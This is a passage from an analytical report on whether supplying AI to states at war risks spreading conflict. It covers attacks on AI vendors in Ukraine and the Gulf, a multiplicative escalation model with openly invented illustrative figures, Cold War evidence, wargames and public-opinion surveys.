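The attacks closely track how easily the attacker could reach a target and how much it risked by provoking a response. Russia uses missiles against vendors' equipment in Kyiv, where it is already fighting. In NATO countries, the suspected attacks are fires and break-ins that Russia can deny, and the United States itself has suffered neither kind of attack over AI. Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the Gulf, which were within easy reach, when it was already at war with the United States and had less to lose by provoking it. Iran's explanations for the attacks then changed from month to month.

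This explanation predicts that Russia will not fire a missile at a factory in Germany while it still fears NATO, and such a strike would count heavily against the explanation. Otherwise it could fit almost any outcome, because a Russian attack on a company can be attributed to low risk and the absence of one to deterrence. It also explains where adversaries attack better than whom they attack, so it does not fully account for why Iran kept choosing Amazon.

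On this view, threats against vendors make sense as low-effort attempts to frighten them. Experts disagree about how well Russian pressure works. Frederick and colleagues concluded in 2023 that none of Moscow's escalatory measures seemed to have changed Ukrainian or NATO behaviour as Putin wanted, and that they had mostly hardened opposition. Allison finds that nuclear intimidation had some success in limiting Western military aid. Both can be right if the threats delayed help without stopping it. The United States, for example, did not let Ukraine fire ATACMS into Russia until November 2024.

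None of the six cases shows a war spreading to a new country because of AI. Cost and deterrence best explain the outcomes in the table, and the drones, images and intelligence mattered to adversaries mainly as military help. AI does seem to have added some convenient targets.

### A model of how smaller wars become great-power wars

The worst outcome would be a war between great powers, which is too rare for six cases to reveal much about. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the danger into parts. They consider all wars other than those between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. For direct escalation, their model multiplies four factors, written here with simpler letters:

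W × I × E × (1 − D)

W is how often smaller wars occur. I is the share of them in which great powers become involved on opposing sides, and E is the share of those in which their involvement creates pressure to escalate. D is the share of those cases that governments defuse, so 1 − D is the share they fail to defuse. The paper calls the product a probability, but if W is a number of wars per decade, it is the expected number of great-power wars per decade.

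Kempkey and colleagues do not put numbers on these factors. The numbers below are invented, only to show how the multiplication works.

| Invented scenario | Smaller wars per decade (W) | Great powers involved (I) | Pressure to escalate (E) | De-escalation fails (1 − D) | Great-power wars per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI supply | 50 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| AI makes involvement more common | 50 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.075 |
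| AI also makes involvement less provocative | 50 | 30% | 6% | 5% | 0.045 |
| AI only makes crises harder to defuse | 50 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.10 |

Without AI supply, the 50 wars produce ten with great powers on opposing sides and one dangerous crisis. Governments fail to defuse one crisis in 20, so there is a great-power war about every 200 years. If cheap software draws great powers into 50% more wars, the risk also rises by 50%. But if software provokes less than troops do, the risk can end up lower than before. With these numbers, that requires the pressure to escalate to fall by more than a third.

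The number of great-power wars is most sensitive to the last factor. If governments defuse 90 per cent of crises instead of 95 per cent, the number of such wars doubles.

In Ukraine, the supply of AI is very unlikely to have changed the first two factors, because Russia started the war itself and the United States was arming Ukraine before Palantir's chief executive went to Kyiv. To spread this war, AI would have to make escalation more likely or harder to stop.

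#### What held in the Cold War

The Cold War had dozens of proxy wars, and none of them became a direct war between the superpowers. The paper acknowledges that this is awkward for its argument, but argues that the pressure to escalate was high and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. In a separate study of 58 cases, great powers' commitments to defend an ally failed to prevent an adversary from escalating in 41.4 per cent.

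The false alarms are good evidence of nuclear danger in general, but they are little evidence about proxy wars. The fact that no proxy war has led to a superpower war is not very informative either, because the sample is small. If there had been 40 proxy wars, each with an independent 7 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none did. The record rules out a very high risk per war, but not one that most people would find alarming.

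Kempkey and colleagues attribute the Cold War's good record to channels of communication, decisions that took hours instead of seconds, some distance between patrons and the forces they backed, and nuclear limits that both sides recognised. They worry that AI could weaken these safeguards, for example through autonomous weapons that hit the wrong target or disinformation during a crisis.

The cases give mixed support to that worry. Communication still worked in November 2024, when Russia warned Washington before firing the Oreshnik, and Allison reports that soon after the invasion the two militaries set up a line to avoid accidental clashes. AI has made it faster to find targets, but Western governments still took more than ten weeks to blame Russia for the Viasat attack. The distance between patron and client looks smaller where the patron can limit the client's drones.

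#### The paper's other caveats

Kempkey and colleagues think AI is "somewhat likely" to raise the risk through proxy escalation. They say the increase may be small, and that they are more confident that the risk would rise than about how much. They do not estimate the total risk of great-power war. Their assessment assumes that weaker states and armed groups will get capable AI systems, but they do not predict when.

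The factors are not independent either. The authors point out that deeper involvement may come with better ways of denying it, so E could fall as I rises. They cite Russia's use of proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, which avoided the confrontation with NATO that followed its open invasion in 2022. It may therefore be wrong to change one number in the table without changing the others. RAND's *Understanding Escalation* goes further, arguing that the risk of escalation is subjective and nonlinear and can't be reduced to one number. Multiplying the factors is still useful for identifying which one two people disagree about.

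A second model in the paper covers indirect effects, such as mistrust or an arms race, which make later crises more likely. Ukraine's battlefield data could matter more through these effects than through any attack on a supplier. If the American, Russian and Chinese militaries all conclude from the war that they need more autonomous weapons, the danger may appear years later and somewhere else, and it would not show up in a table of attacks on suppliers.

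### Wargames and surveys

The most relevant wargame took place in 2025 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Corporations in the Crosshairs* (Lin-Greenberg, Harris and Cebul, 2026) describes how 29 experts, including business executives and retired generals, played out a new crisis over Ukraine set in 2030. Three teams represented the American, European and Russian governments, and a fourth represented companies. The game lasted two days (MIT Wargaming Lab, *Flagship Games*).

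The researchers found that cyberattacks and physical attacks on commercial property could trigger escalation, which challenges the view that such targets are less provocative than military ones. They also found that business leaders could give governments important information and help, but might put their companies' interests first. A single game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. In the real war, NATO countries did not escalate militarily over the Viasat cyberattack or the suspected sabotage.

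In a 2023 war game described in SpaceNews, a terrorist group in Pakistan used a Chinese commercial satellite service to guide drones against an Indian nuclear air base. India damaged the Chinese satellite, China attacked satellites shared by India and an American company, and the United States disabled a Chinese satellite with a cyberattack. The organisers wrote the terrorist attack into the scenario, so the game isn't evidence that such an attack is likely, but it shows how a customer's customer could draw a supplier into a conflict. Washington suspects that Chinese satellite images reached the Houthis and Iran in a similar way.

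A 2024 game about Taiwan, also described in SpaceNews, included a team playing the satellite company Eutelsat OneWeb. As the crisis grew, the team refused to give Taiwan any help beyond its existing contracts because it worried about shareholders and the Chinese market. Commercial caution can therefore limit a company's involvement, but in this game it led Taiwan to ask Washington for military help instead. The organisers played China themselves, so the game is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a vendor.

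Surveys have tested how the public reacts to attacks, but most have not asked about suppliers. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave on cyberattacks. People supported harsher retaliation when they thought an attack was more severe, and the harm done mattered more than whether the target was a business or the military. This agrees with the MIT game's finding that commercial targets are not automatically safer to attack. It also fits the mild response to the Viasat attack, in which nobody died.

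Hedgecock and Sukin, in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage, the timing and the certainty about who was responsible. They argue that covertness, which covers timing and certainty, affects escalation most. If doubt about the culprit weakens demands for retaliation, hiring arsonists over Telegram would make sense for Russia even though they are less reliable than missiles.

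Other surveys measure support for Ukraine or for military AI in general. *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* (Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner) reports experiments with 10,011 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents strongly supported Ukraine's sovereignty, but the risk of escalation also mattered to them, more than economic costs did. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) analyses survey responses about military AI from 9,000 people in nine countries.

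No known survey experiment has tested how leaders or the public judge a foreign company that supplies AI to their enemy. A useful one would describe the same deadly strike to all respondents and vary whether the enemy received targeting software or a missile, and whether a company or its government supplied it. If respondents blamed the supplier state equally in all four versions, neither the kind of help nor who supplied it would matter much to public opinion. Leaders might still react differently, because they have to consider how the supplier state could retaliate.
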